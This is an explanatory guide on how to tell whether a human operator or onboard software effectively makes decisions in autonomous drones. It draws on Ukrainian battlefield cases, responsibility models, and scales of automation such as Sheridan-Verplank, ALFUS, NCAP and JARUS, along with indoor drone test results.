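# Measuring when a human operator stops being the effective decision-maker in autonomous drone systems

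## What it means for an operator to be the effective decision-maker

An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft whose software does part of the work that a pilot would otherwise do by hand, from holding the aircraft level to choosing where it lands or what it strikes. Most such drones still have a human operator who launches the aircraft, watches a screen and has the authority to confirm an attack, break off a landing or call the aircraft home. How much the operator affects the result varies a good deal, even between systems whose written descriptions are similar. The *effective decision-maker* is the party, human or machine, whose choice changes the outcome, regardless of who holds formal authority. A machine's "choice" here is a software output that fixes one result where several were possible, and it involves no thinking.

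The problem arises in civil flying as well as in war, but much of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies fly cheap drones with onboard recognition software. Manufacturers and one side's officials supply a large part of that evidence, so an assessor should allow for possible bias.

### The drone and its chain of functions

The aircraft in a small drone system carries an autopilot, a circuit board whose software reads the motion and position sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. It also carries a camera and, on many newer models, a separate computer that runs image-recognition software. A radio link sends commands to the aircraft and returns video and flight data. The operator works from a ground station, which may be a rack of screens or just a hand controller and a pair of goggles. Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small, cheap type common in Ukraine,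 steer by the live picture from the onboard camera.

The onboard computer does the most to change the operator's role, and it is easy to add. In *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a speaker described the FPV drone as a universal base. Engineers attach a module with a camera and a chip, and the drone gains autonomous navigation and automatic target recognition. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law prices its module from $150, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A photograph of the airframe is therefore poor evidence of whether the operator or the software makes the decisions.

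A drone mission is a sequence of functions. The drone has to stay level, hold a course and navigate to an area. There, a person or software has to detect objects in the camera image, recognise what they are and choose one. The drone then approaches the object and detonates, releases a payload or lands. A delivery drone searching for a landing site follows much the same sequence as an attack drone, but looks for clear ground instead of a vehicle.

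Software can take over one function without taking over the others. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI in Ukraine improves particular functions, such as target recognition and navigation over the last stretch of a flight, but does not make whole systems autonomous. Some of these transfers take no important decision away from the operator. Autopilots stabilise nearly every small drone, for example, and no one concludes that the pilot has lost control of the mission. Transferring the choice of target matters more, because that choice determines most of the consequences.

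According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a single FPV strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The pilot may have no say in what the drone attacks. "Operator" here means whichever of these people has authority over the decision being examined.

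### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human operator's role with three phrases. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief on Ukraine's front line, defines them by who must authorise the use of force.

With a human *in the loop*, the machine can act only with the human's consent. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* gives the maker's account of such a drone, the Kolibri 10. Its software draws a rectangle around each possible target, including some the operator might have missed. Once the operator confirms the attack, the drone steers itself to the target, even if jamming breaks the radio link.

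With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless the human stops it. The Cipher Brief's example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception. The argument for this arrangement is that waiting for approvals during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But a machine that fires within fractions of a second leaves its supervisor very little time to stop it, so the label "on the loop" may not be accurate.

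*Out of the loop* means that the machine acts and no human can intervene. Russia's V2U attack drone appears to work this way. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted V2Us, which found enough computing power for recognition and decision software but none of the communication parts that an operator would need for control.

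The phrases are convenient shorthand, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that they are not universally agreed legal categories. The degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it and whether the operator can step in before it strikes.

### Formal authority and actual effect

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish *role responsibility* from *causal responsibility*. Role responsibility covers the duties that an organisation assigns to the operator and for which the operator must answer. Causal responsibility is the operator's actual contribution to what happens. A drone pilot can have full role responsibility while having almost no causal responsibility.

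Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, give several reasons why an operator may be responsible for a decision without effectively controlling it. Sometimes the operator lacks the authority to do what the role demands. For example, a pilot might be held responsible for where a drone lands even though its landing software doesn't respond to the control stick. Sometimes the operator has the authority, but the system's design makes it hard to use. If the screen shows a rectangle labeled "tank" over a picture too blurred to check, the operator can press "reject" but has no independent grounds for doing so.

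The remaining reason applies even to a capable operator with full authority. Causal responsibility depends on outcomes, which depend partly on chance and on how good the machine is. Suppose the software proposes the right target 98 times in 100 and the operator catches one of the two mistakes. The operator had authority over all 100 cases but changed the result in only one. That change may have mattered enormously to the people nearby, but the operator had little effect on the overall results.

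Douer and Meyer conclude from a mathematical model of such systems that the human's share of responsibility is often low even when the human performs major functions. For this reason, they call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading, along with appeals to *meaningful human control*, the disputed standard that humans must have real, informed control over the use of force. The result deserves some caution because it comes from a model and not from observation of drone crews. The model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how well human and machine perform, and it leaves out time. It shows that a human in the loop can have little effect, but an assessor has to find out whether this is true of a particular crew.

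Evidence from the field points the same way but is limited. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera feeds for enemy equipment, can identify up to 12,000 items a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and humans then validate the targets. At that peak rate, a new item appears about every 50 seconds. The article raises the possibility that exhausted analysts will "rubber-stamp" what the software offers. It gives no approval rates for Avengers and does not state how many analysts share the work, so it provides a reason to measure whether this happens but does not show that it does.

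Douer and Meyer note that the law may hold a person fully responsible for harm that person had no adequate means to prevent. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human in this position, who absorbs the blame when the system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

### Contextual response and independent decision

A drone can act by itself without taking a decision away from its operator. In a *contextual response*, the drone adapts how it carries out a choice the operator has already made. It makes an *independent decision* when it settles something the operator left open, such as which object to strike or whether to strike at all.

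Follow-me mode, found on many civil drones, is a simple case of contextual response. EU rules define it as a mode in which the aircraft constantly follows the remote pilot within a predetermined radius (EUR-Lex, 2025). Because the pilot has already chosen whom the drone follows and how closely, the drone is still carrying out the pilot's choice if it swerves around a tree.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a military equivalent, a test of The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone outside Kyiv. The pilot flew the drone by hand and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the stick and the drone flew to the moving car by itself. The onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres of a flight. The Kyiv Independent compares this kind of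 target lock to a digital camera's focus tracking, and adds that the drone keeps to the target its pilot clicked on even after interference breaks the connection. The pilot still decides what the drone hits, but cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. An operator may therefore be the effective decision-maker about the target and yet be unable to stop the strike if, say, a child runs into the road.

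Suppose a civilian delivery drone's battery runs low over a town. Its software compares a lawn, a flat roof and a car park as landing sites, and lands the drone on the roof. This is an independent decision because the operator had told the drone to make a delivery but had expressed no view on any of the three sites.

The military example is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, reported by Hindustan Times from a New York Times investigation. Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 km behind the front, with no radio link back to them. One drone's software then chose a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, and three people died. Investigators based this account on wreckage that had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator,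 and on code specifying the drone's targets, which they read from an unencrypted computer module. They worked on the Ukrainian side, and their identification of the target is only probable. If the account is right, humans chose the area and the type of target, but the software chose the specific object.

Some cases are hard to classify because humans can leave more or less of a decision open. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones would have to hunt for them one by one. A drone that had tracked one of the original tanks throughout would be making a contextual response, but a drone that attacks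 any tank it finds nearby, assuming it belonged to the formation, is making a decision the commander never made.

These are working definitions, because no standard fixes the boundary. Official definitions of autonomy turn on other things, and they disagree:

- The EU rules call an operation autonomous if the remote pilot is unable to intervene.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in EASA's *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, reserves the word for a drone that can cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot, and calls a drone on a pre-set route merely automatic.
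- The US Department of Defense looks at whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

A drone that has lost its link on the way to a car its pilot marked is autonomous by the EU's test, since the pilot cannot intervene, but semi-autonomous by the American test, since the pilot selected the target. It would hardly pass the aviation agency's test. An international definition is not close either. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a United Nations review conference in Geneva extended its work on autonomous weapons by two years in November 2026, after government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal nature.

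### Four questions, and why one label cannot answer them

To find out whether the operator is the effective decision-maker, an assessor must answer four questions:

1. Which decisions does the mission contain, and who or what makes each of them?
2. Could the operator intervene in time to change the outcome?
3. Does the operator catch the machine's errors?
4. How much of the outcome depends on the operator?

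Whether an operator has time to respond, notices errors, and can still affect the outcome are separate questions. An operator with ten seconds to spare may still approve every wrong proposal, and one who is good at spotting errors cannot correct them if the picture arrives too late for any command to take effect.

A single label for a drone, such as "human in the loop" or a rank on a numbered scale of automation, is not enough to identify the effective decision-maker, because the label may change with the rules of use while the machine stays the same. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out an entire mission by itself. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. The hardware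 is not enough to identify the decision-maker either. According to Hindustan Times, a drone that homes in on a target the pilot chose and one that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer.

A single label for the whole drone also combines functions that have little in common. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) cites a British code of practice for unmanned vessels, under which levels of control may differ between functions aboard the same craft. They may also change from minute to minute. The Lupynis pilot, for example, flew by hand until the red flash and did nothing afterwards.

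Even when a label such as "human in the loop" is accurate for a single decision, it describes only who must give permission. Two crews could operate the same drone under the same rule that a human must confirm each strike. One crew gets a clear picture for 20 seconds and rejects the proposals that look wrong, while the other gets two seconds of broken video and confirms everything. Both have a human in the loop, but replacing the second crew with a script that confirms every proposal would not change any of the strikes.

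## Scales of automation, from remote control to full autonomy

A level of automation is a rank on a scale that runs from full human control to full machine control. Engineers have published such scales since the 1970s, and an assessor will find them in sales brochures, test reports and regulations. Some are based on who must approve an action, others on what the aircraft can do, and one on how many minutes the operator spends interacting with the machine. The same drone can therefore rank high on one scale and low on another, so an assessor needs to know which scale a level comes from to interpret it.

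### Ten levels of authority

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It lists ten ways for a human and a computer to share a decision. The National Academies reproduce the version that the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, has adopted:

1. The computer offers no help. The human decides and acts alone.
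2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its own software determines whether to inform the human.
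10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the human.

The human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer begins to act before the human hears about it, if the human hears at all. The scale doesn't record whether the human still has time to stop the action. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the human learns, so the gap between 7 and 10 matters much less to an assessor than the gap between 5 and 6.

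The shipping bureau groups levels 6 and 7 as "semi-autonomy" and describes them as having a human in the loop. But at level 6 the machine goes ahead unless the human objects, and at level 7 it doesn't wait. In a document based on this grouping, "human in the loop" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the machine needs consent.

Software can influence the outcome well before level 6. Suppose recognition software marks two of five vehicles in a field as possible targets. This is level 3 however the operator uses the marks. If the operator checks all five vehicles, the marks are only suggestions, but if the operator considers only the marked two, the software has already excluded the other three.

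The ten levels work well for a single decision with a clear moment of approval, such as a strike or the choice of a landing site. They work poorly for continuous tasks such as steering, because nobody proposes or approves each movement of the stick. Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023) add in *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments* that the scale ignores the difficulty of the task and the surroundings, so a drone that crosses an empty field by itself gets the same level as one that crosses a forest.

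### One level for each stage of a decision

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed giving a system four levels of automation instead of one, for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each stage can be more or less automated regardless of the other three.

Suppose a delivery drone needs to land. Its camera collects images, its software finds three clear sites, the pilot picks one, and the drone lands itself. Automation is high at every stage except the third. If the manufacturer then updates the software to pick the site too, only the third stage changes, but the software now makes the decision instead of the pilot. A single automation scale for the whole aircraft might not reflect this change.

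Bureau Veritas, another ship-certification body, uses a similar division in a 2019 scale that the National Academies also reproduce. At degree A0, the system gathers information and the human does everything else. At A1, the system takes over analysis. At A2, it also initiates the action, but the human must confirm the decision. At A3, the authority to decide also passes from the human to the system. A4 assigns all four functions as A3 does, but the system informs the human only in an emergency.

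The four-stage model is the best general choice for an assessor who knows how the system works, because it rates the automation of decisions separately from that of the other stages. But the assessor has to consider the level for decisions together with the level for analysis, because an operator who can't check the software's analysis has little basis for making the final decision.

### ALFUS: the mission, the surroundings and the human

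In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened a working group to agree on terms and measures for unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. Its framework is called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. The group began with vocabulary, and Huang (2004), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, defines four operating modes:

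- **Remote control.** The operator watches the vehicle directly, without video, and controls it continuously. The vehicle takes no initiative.
- **Teleoperation.** The operator works from video or other sensor feedback, and either controls the motors directly or keeps setting short-range goals. The vehicle may take limited initiative in reaching them.
- **Semi-autonomous.** The human, the vehicle or both plan and conduct the mission, with varying amounts of interaction.
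- **Fully autonomous.** The vehicle accomplishes its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention.

Under these definitions, a pilot who flies an FPV drone through goggles is teleoperating it, although most people would call that remote control. The 2008 edition's definition of full autonomy, which the National Academies quote, also requires the vehicle to adapt to operational and environmental conditions. A drone that flies a fixed route and can't react to anything on the way could therefore meet the 2004 definition but not the 2008 one.

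The ALFUS modes are coarse and separate from its levels. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) uses three axes for the levels: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. It explains why all three are needed with the example of a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without human help but hardly counts as highly autonomous.

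Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the coordination they require and the uncertainty. The group proposed measuring environmental complexity with a "solution ratio", the number of choices open to the machine divided by the number that would meet the mission's objectives. In an open field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If a drone in a cluttered street has eight possible headings and only two are safe, the ratio is 4. If no heading is safe, the ratio is infinite.

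Human independence is the axis that bears on who decides, and the framework lists five metrics for it:

- **Initiative in communication.** At the bottom, the machine relies on humans to decide what it communicates. Further up it asks the operator for approval, and at the top it identifies the right people and negotiates with them.
- **Intervention time.** This is the share of mission time during which operators interact with the vehicle.
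- **Planning.** This is the share of the mission plan that humans prepared in advance.
- **Level of interaction.** The human may command individual servos (the small motors that move a vehicle's parts), the autopilot, the route, mission tasks, tactical goals, strategic goals or just the mission as a whole. Independence rises in that order.
- **Workload.** The group had not settled how to measure this. Its ideas included counting mouse clicks and timing how long the operator can look away from the screen.

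The group also considered Sheridan's levels as a further metric, under the name "robotic independence".

The planning metric is titled as a ratio of human planning time to mission time, but its description refers to the portion of the plan that humans made. A pilot who spends an hour planning a 20-minute flight scores 300 per cent by the title, whereas a score based on the description cannot exceed 100 per cent. Any report that uses the metric has to state which version it uses.

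Huang and colleagues then summarise the human-independence axis in a table of reference levels from 0 to 10, and let users define the levels in between:

| Level | What the human does | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operates the vehicle by remote control | None given |
| 1 | Decides, and provides waypoints | 66–95% |
| 4 | Approves decisions, and provides tactical goals | 36–65% |
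| 7 | Receives information, and provides strategic goals | 6–35% |
| 10 | Almost nothing | Approaching zero |

The table pairs more human interaction time with more human authority, but the two don't always go together. For example, a pilot might steer an attack drone for 19 minutes of a 20-minute flight, after which software picks the target. The pilot interacts for 95 per cent of the mission, which is level 1, where "human decides", although software made the decision to attack that target. Another drone might fly itself for 20 minutes, except for 30 seconds in which its operator studies the picture and picks the target. Its operator interacts for 2.5 per cent of the mission, which puts the drone near level 10 despite the operator's choice of target.

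An assessor can avoid this mistake by applying the metrics to one decision at a time. The framework supports this because its evaluation begins by breaking the mission into subtasks and scoring the lowest-level ones.

The same document describes another way to set the level, by who performs seven functions: sensing, perceiving, analysing, communicating, planning, decision-making and acting. The five reference levels are remote control or teleoperation, human lead, shared, machine lead and fully autonomous. "Shared" means that human and machine each contribute about half the effort, for which Huang and colleagues suggest a range of 45 to 55 per cent. Individual programmes can change that range and add their own levels, as in the document's examples with eight and eleven levels, so "Level 5" in one programme may have no equivalent in another. Under this method, a human's presence alone does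 not count as a contribution, and a supervisor may watch the screen for a whole flight without performing any of the seven functions.

ALFUS distinguishes a *nominal* level of autonomy, which characterises a machine or task in general, from an *instantaneous* level, which can vary during the mission as conditions change. Huang and colleagues usually mean the nominal level, and they list the relationship between the two as an open issue. To establish who made a particular decision, an assessor needs the instantaneous level at that moment. The Lupynis drone, which has a target lock, might have a nominal rating of semi-autonomous, but if its radio link fails on the final approach, no human can interact with it for those last seconds.

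The three axes can be combined into one number, but the working group thought this over-simplified. In its example, scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence add up to 15, but so do 2, 5 and 8, and 7, 2 and 6. Human independence ranges from 5 to 8 across these equal totals. An assessor who receives a single ALFUS score should ask for the three separate scores.

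ALFUS is useful for comparing drones that fly different missions in different places, but it is less useful as a ready-made test. The 2007 document leaves many of its measurement scales for later work and provisionally allows only weights of zero and one, so a metric either counts fully or is left out.

### Scales that rank the aircraft

Other scales start from what the aircraft can do. Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed his Autonomous Control Levels for unmanned aircraft in 2002. Donald and colleagues describe them as running from 0, for an aircraft under a pilot's full remote control, to 10, for a human-like system, with a separate level for each of four metrics of autonomous behaviour. The middle and upper levels involve several aircraft working together, so a lone camera drone stays near the bottom however well it flies. The scale is suitable for comparing the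 capabilities of military aircraft but, like Sheridan's, does not account for mission difficulty.

In the civil market, an assessor is most likely to meet a six-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. *The 5 Levels of Drone Autonomy* (Radovic, 2019) explains a version published by Drone Industry Insights, a market-research firm. At level 0 the pilot controls every movement, as in drone racing. A level 1 drone can hold its position or altitude. At level 2 the drone flies a pre-programmed path while the pilot monitors it. A level 3 drone that meets a treetop on its path stops and alerts the pilot, who steers around it. A level 4 drone finds its own way around. A level 5 drone would need no human in any conditions, and Radovic knew of no such drone in 2019. An extra level, 3+, covers drones that are kept in a box on site and take off on a schedule.

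Radovic writes that a truly autonomous drone would choose its destination and route, but the levels mostly rank how well the drone flies. The example for level 4, "high automation", is a drone that follows a person and avoids obstacles. This follow-me mode is only a contextual response. The boxed drone at level 3+ may survey a mine twice a week with nobody watching, but a human set its path and timetable.

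*The Challenges of Building Truly Robust Robotic Autonomy*, a 2024 conference paper from the drone-software company Exyn Technologies, bases its scale on who performs the "dynamic flight task", which covers flying the aircraft, watching for objects and responding to them. The task explicitly excludes choosing the destination and waypoints. Even at level 5, the operator sets a high-level objective and decides whether to engage the system. Exyn also divides level 4 into three parts according to how well the drone interprets obstacles. At the highest, 4C, a search-and-rescue drone that finds a survivor can decide whether to stop exploring and bring medical support. Drones at lower levels make no such independent decisions, and the label "level 4" alone does not show whether a drone can make them.

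Under Exyn's definitions, the operator's power to intervene also changes with the level. Up to level 3, the system disengages immediately when the operator asks, but at levels 4 and 5 it may delay. Exyn sells autonomy software, so its proposed scale comes from an interested party, but it is still useful to ask any manufacturer whether its system can delay disengagement.

In *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Hertel, Donald and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Lowell rated seven small drones using a framework called Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP). A non-contextual score rates only the drone's own equipment and software, whereas a contextual score also takes account of the mission and the surroundings. A drone gets level 0 if it only has sensors, 1 if it builds a model of its surroundings, 2 if it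 can also plan, and 3 if it can carry out its plan without human help. Three of the seven drones reached level 3, described as full autonomy. The features behind those ratings included obstacle avoidance, automatic landing, target tracking and return-to-home.

They also scored each drone's components on ten features, such as flight time, weight and number of pre-programmed behaviours. The scores have to be converted to a common scale before they can be added, and there are several ways to do this. With all ten features weighted equally, one of the seven drones ranked last by two of these methods and second by another, using the same data. A difference of a few places in such a ranking may therefore come from the choice of method.

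### Civil aviation scales

Aviation authorities have moved towards rating individual functions. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) is a framework from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking of Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators. It assesses the automation of functions within a proposed unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operation, using levels and a method for judging the effect on safety. It sets out the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level, which makes it the natural choice for an assessor preparing or reviewing a civil safety case. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) extends the group's work from the aircraft to the airspace around it.

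In its 2023 roadmap for artificial intelligence, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate scale with three levels: assistance to the human, teaming between human and machine, and advanced automation. The scale rates each application of AI, so one drone could have functions at different levels. The FAA, the American regulator, cites both the JARUS work and EASA's roadmap in its safety framework for aircraft automation.

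ISO's *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* is the final draft of an international standard, now in the approval phase. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by how the work is divided between human and machine. It covers civil aircraft and, as its title indicates, flight control. A drone rated at a high level would therefore do its own flying, but a person might still choose what it films or where it delivers.

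### One camera drone on every scale

A hypothetical 20-minute flight by a camera drone shows how the scales differ. The pilot steers for 18 minutes while watching the video, and the drone swerves around any obstacle and then displays a warning. When the battery runs low, a countdown appears on the screen, and unless the pilot cancels, the drone spends the last two minutes flying home by itself. The placings below apply each scale's definitions to these two functions, obstacle avoidance and automatic return, and some are matters of judgment.

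| Scale | Avoiding an obstacle | Returning home |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | 7: acts, then informs | 6: acts unless the pilot vetoes |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, four stages | High at all four | High, but lower for the decision because of the veto |
| Clough, 0–10 | Low, but above 0 | Low, but above 0 |
| ALFUS operating mode | Teleoperation, with limited initiative | Semi-autonomous |
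| ALFUS human independence, by time | 1 for the whole flight (90% interaction) | Close to 10 during the return |
| Drone Industry Insights, 0–5 | 4 | No level given |
| Exyn Technologies, 0–5 | 3, although 4A also fits | 2 |
| NCAP, 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| JARUS | Depends on the operation | Depends on the operation |
| EASA roadmap, 1–3 | Depends on the AI application, if any | Depends on the AI application, if any |

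The drone reaches the top of NCAP and almost the bottom of ALFUS human independence. Both placings are correct, because NCAP rates the drone's ability to model, plan and act, while ALFUS, applied to the whole flight, counts the minutes the pilot spent steering. The industry scales also disagree, even though both derive from the automation levels for cars. Drone Industry Insights puts steering around an obstacle at level 4, while Exyn allows object avoidance at level 3. Drone Industry Insights puts only warning the pilot about an obstacle at level 1, so "obstacle avoidance" in a brochure could mean any level from 1 to 4.

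Both functions are contextual responses, as long as the pilot chose the home point and accepted the battery rule before take-off. None of their high placings means that the drone has taken over an important decision. If the software could also choose a different landing place on the way, only the scales with a separate level for decisions would probably show the change.

### The tests of seven small drones

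Donald and colleagues, also at Lowell, tried to turn ALFUS into a practical test. They used the same seven models as the NCAP study, among them the Skydio X2D and the Parrot ANAFI USA, and identified them in the results only by letters. All the tests took place indoors:

- **Endurance.** The drone flew continuously in a figure of eight.
- **Navigation.** It flew through corridors (a hallway, a tunnel, a stairwell and a shaft) and through apertures (a door and a window).
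- **Room clearing.** It inspected a room whose walls, floor and ceiling carried eye-test symbols of decreasing size.
- **Take-off and landing.** It used flat ground and slopes of 5 and 10 degrees, in some cases with obstructions overhead or to the side.

The scoring uses fuzzy logic, which lets a measurement belong partly to two categories, so that a small change doesn't make the score jump. The number of crashes, for instance, may be low, medium or high. Membership of "low" falls steadily from 1 at zero crashes to 0 at 1.25, while membership of "medium" rises from 0 at 0.5 crashes to 1 at 1.5. One crash therefore has a membership of 0.2 in "low" and 0.5 in "medium".

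Each category feeds a rule, and each rule points to one of five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The score *s* is the average of these values, weighted by how strongly each rule applies:

s = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here *z* is a rule's output and *w* is the rule's strength. If the "low" rule's output were 0.75 and the "medium" rule's were 0.5, the drone with one crash would score (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.7, or about 0.57. In the real tests, the rules combine several measurements, such as light level, speed and the size of the opening. The method scores each ALFUS axis this way, and a final set of rules merges these scores into one "autonomy" score per test.

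For the overall score, Donald and colleagues multiplied the test scores together with equal weights, which amounts to taking their geometric mean. A dash marks a test for which a drone has no result:

| Drone | Corridors | Apertures | Take-off | Landing | Endurance | Room clearing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | – | 0.99 | 0.91 | – | – | 0.95 |
| C | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | – | – | 0.92 |
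| E | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 | – | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| G | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| D | – | – | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The overall ranking is weak evidence even of performance. Drone F ranks first based on only two results, take-off and landing, but drones A and G have perfect scores on both and would beat it if only those tests counted. Drone A had or shared the top score in four of the six columns but ranks fourth because it also took the endurance and room-clearing tests, where every participating drone did relatively badly. A buyer would do better to compare the drones test by test.

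The more serious limitation is that Donald and colleagues had no data for the human-independence axis, so they set it to its lowest value, full teleoperation, for every drone in every test. Their published rules for the final step combine only mission complexity and environmental complexity. The resulting "autonomy" scores therefore rank how well a drone performed and don't measure who made the decisions. A slow drone lost marks for endurance. The room-clearing result depended partly on whether the pilot could make out the symbols on the walls through the controller, so a skilled pilot with a good screen could raise a drone's autonomy score.

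The two Lowell studies also put three of the same seven models at opposite ends of the range. The NCAP ratings classed those three as fully autonomous, but the flight tests counted all seven as fully teleoperated.

### Design, use and what a level is still good for

The main objection to levels of automation is that they describe how a system is designed, not how it is used. Three of the Lowell drones could plan and execute a flight, but that doesn't establish whether the software or a pilot was flying on a particular day. Likewise, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers both a crew that checks each proposal and a crew that approves every proposal without checking.

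Some aviation specialists would stop assigning automation levels to whole aircraft, for a related reason. The RPAS Panel's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* calls automation a multi-dimensional concept and proposes describing it by the specific system, task and context. It recommends leaving "autonomy" out of the panel's scope. It still proposes developing a taxonomy of levels, so its objection is to levels that lack context.

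A level of automation can't identify the effective decision-maker, but it can help an assessor decide what to examine, provided that it applies to one function. If the software needs approval to strike, the assessor should examine the approvals and check whether the operator ever refuses. If the software strikes unless someone vetoes it, the most important factors are the length of the veto period and what the operator can see during it. If it strikes without approval or a chance to veto, examining the operator's behaviour during the strike may be a waste of effort, because any human influence came earlier, when someone chose the area, the types of target and the time of launch.

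Knowing a system's level of automation can also reveal false claims about human control. If a manufacturer states that an operator approves every target, but the software never waits for approval, the claim is false regardless of training or intentions.

The description "a level 4 drone" is too vague for these purposes. An assessor needs the name and edition of the scale, the function and the phase of flight, for example "target selection, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, until the radio link fails". Someone else can check that statement against the software and flight records, and add a second entry for what happens after the link fails.

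## Dividing a mission into decisions and finding who makes each

A rating for one function in one phase of flight covers a single decision. Even a ten-minute flight contains several, and the operator may make some while the software makes others, so an assessor has to list them and find out who or what makes each one. The procedure below is a suggested method, not an official standard. It starts with information from manuals, settings and crew interviews, then checks that information with three practical tests.

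### Listing the decisions

A decision point is any moment when the mission could go more than one way and the difference matters. Writing each one as a question with at least two answers, such as "Which of the two trucks?" or "Carry on or break off?", helps distinguish it from a task like "Approach the target."

Counting tasks instead of decisions is misleading. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that a company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor drone's attack cycle, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays an August 2026 Business Insider report. The system identifies, tracks and intercepts the enemy drone. The operator only selects the target and orders the attack, but those two steps determine what the interceptor attacks and whether it attacks.

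VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a mission that shows how to find the decision points. A Ukrainian crew flying a Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous quadcopter, had orders to attack abandoned warehouses where a reconnaissance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone team. The navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed the target. The pilot announced that the drone had locked on, then flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The Bumblebee dived, lost its link near the ground and hit the outer wall.

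This attack involved at least four decisions. Someone chose the warehouses, the navigator confirmed which building to hit, and the pilot committed the drone to the attack. The fourth decision was whether to call off the attack, which no human could do once the link was lost. The software also made many small steering corrections, but these need only one row in the table because they all steered the drone toward the same chosen building.

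The list should include decisions that people make before take-off, such as where to search, which types of object the software looks for and how the drone responds to a lost link. An assessor can stop dividing a decision when its parts would have the same decision-maker, information and deadline.

### What to record for each decision

The assessor records who settles the decision, on what information, and until when someone can still change it.

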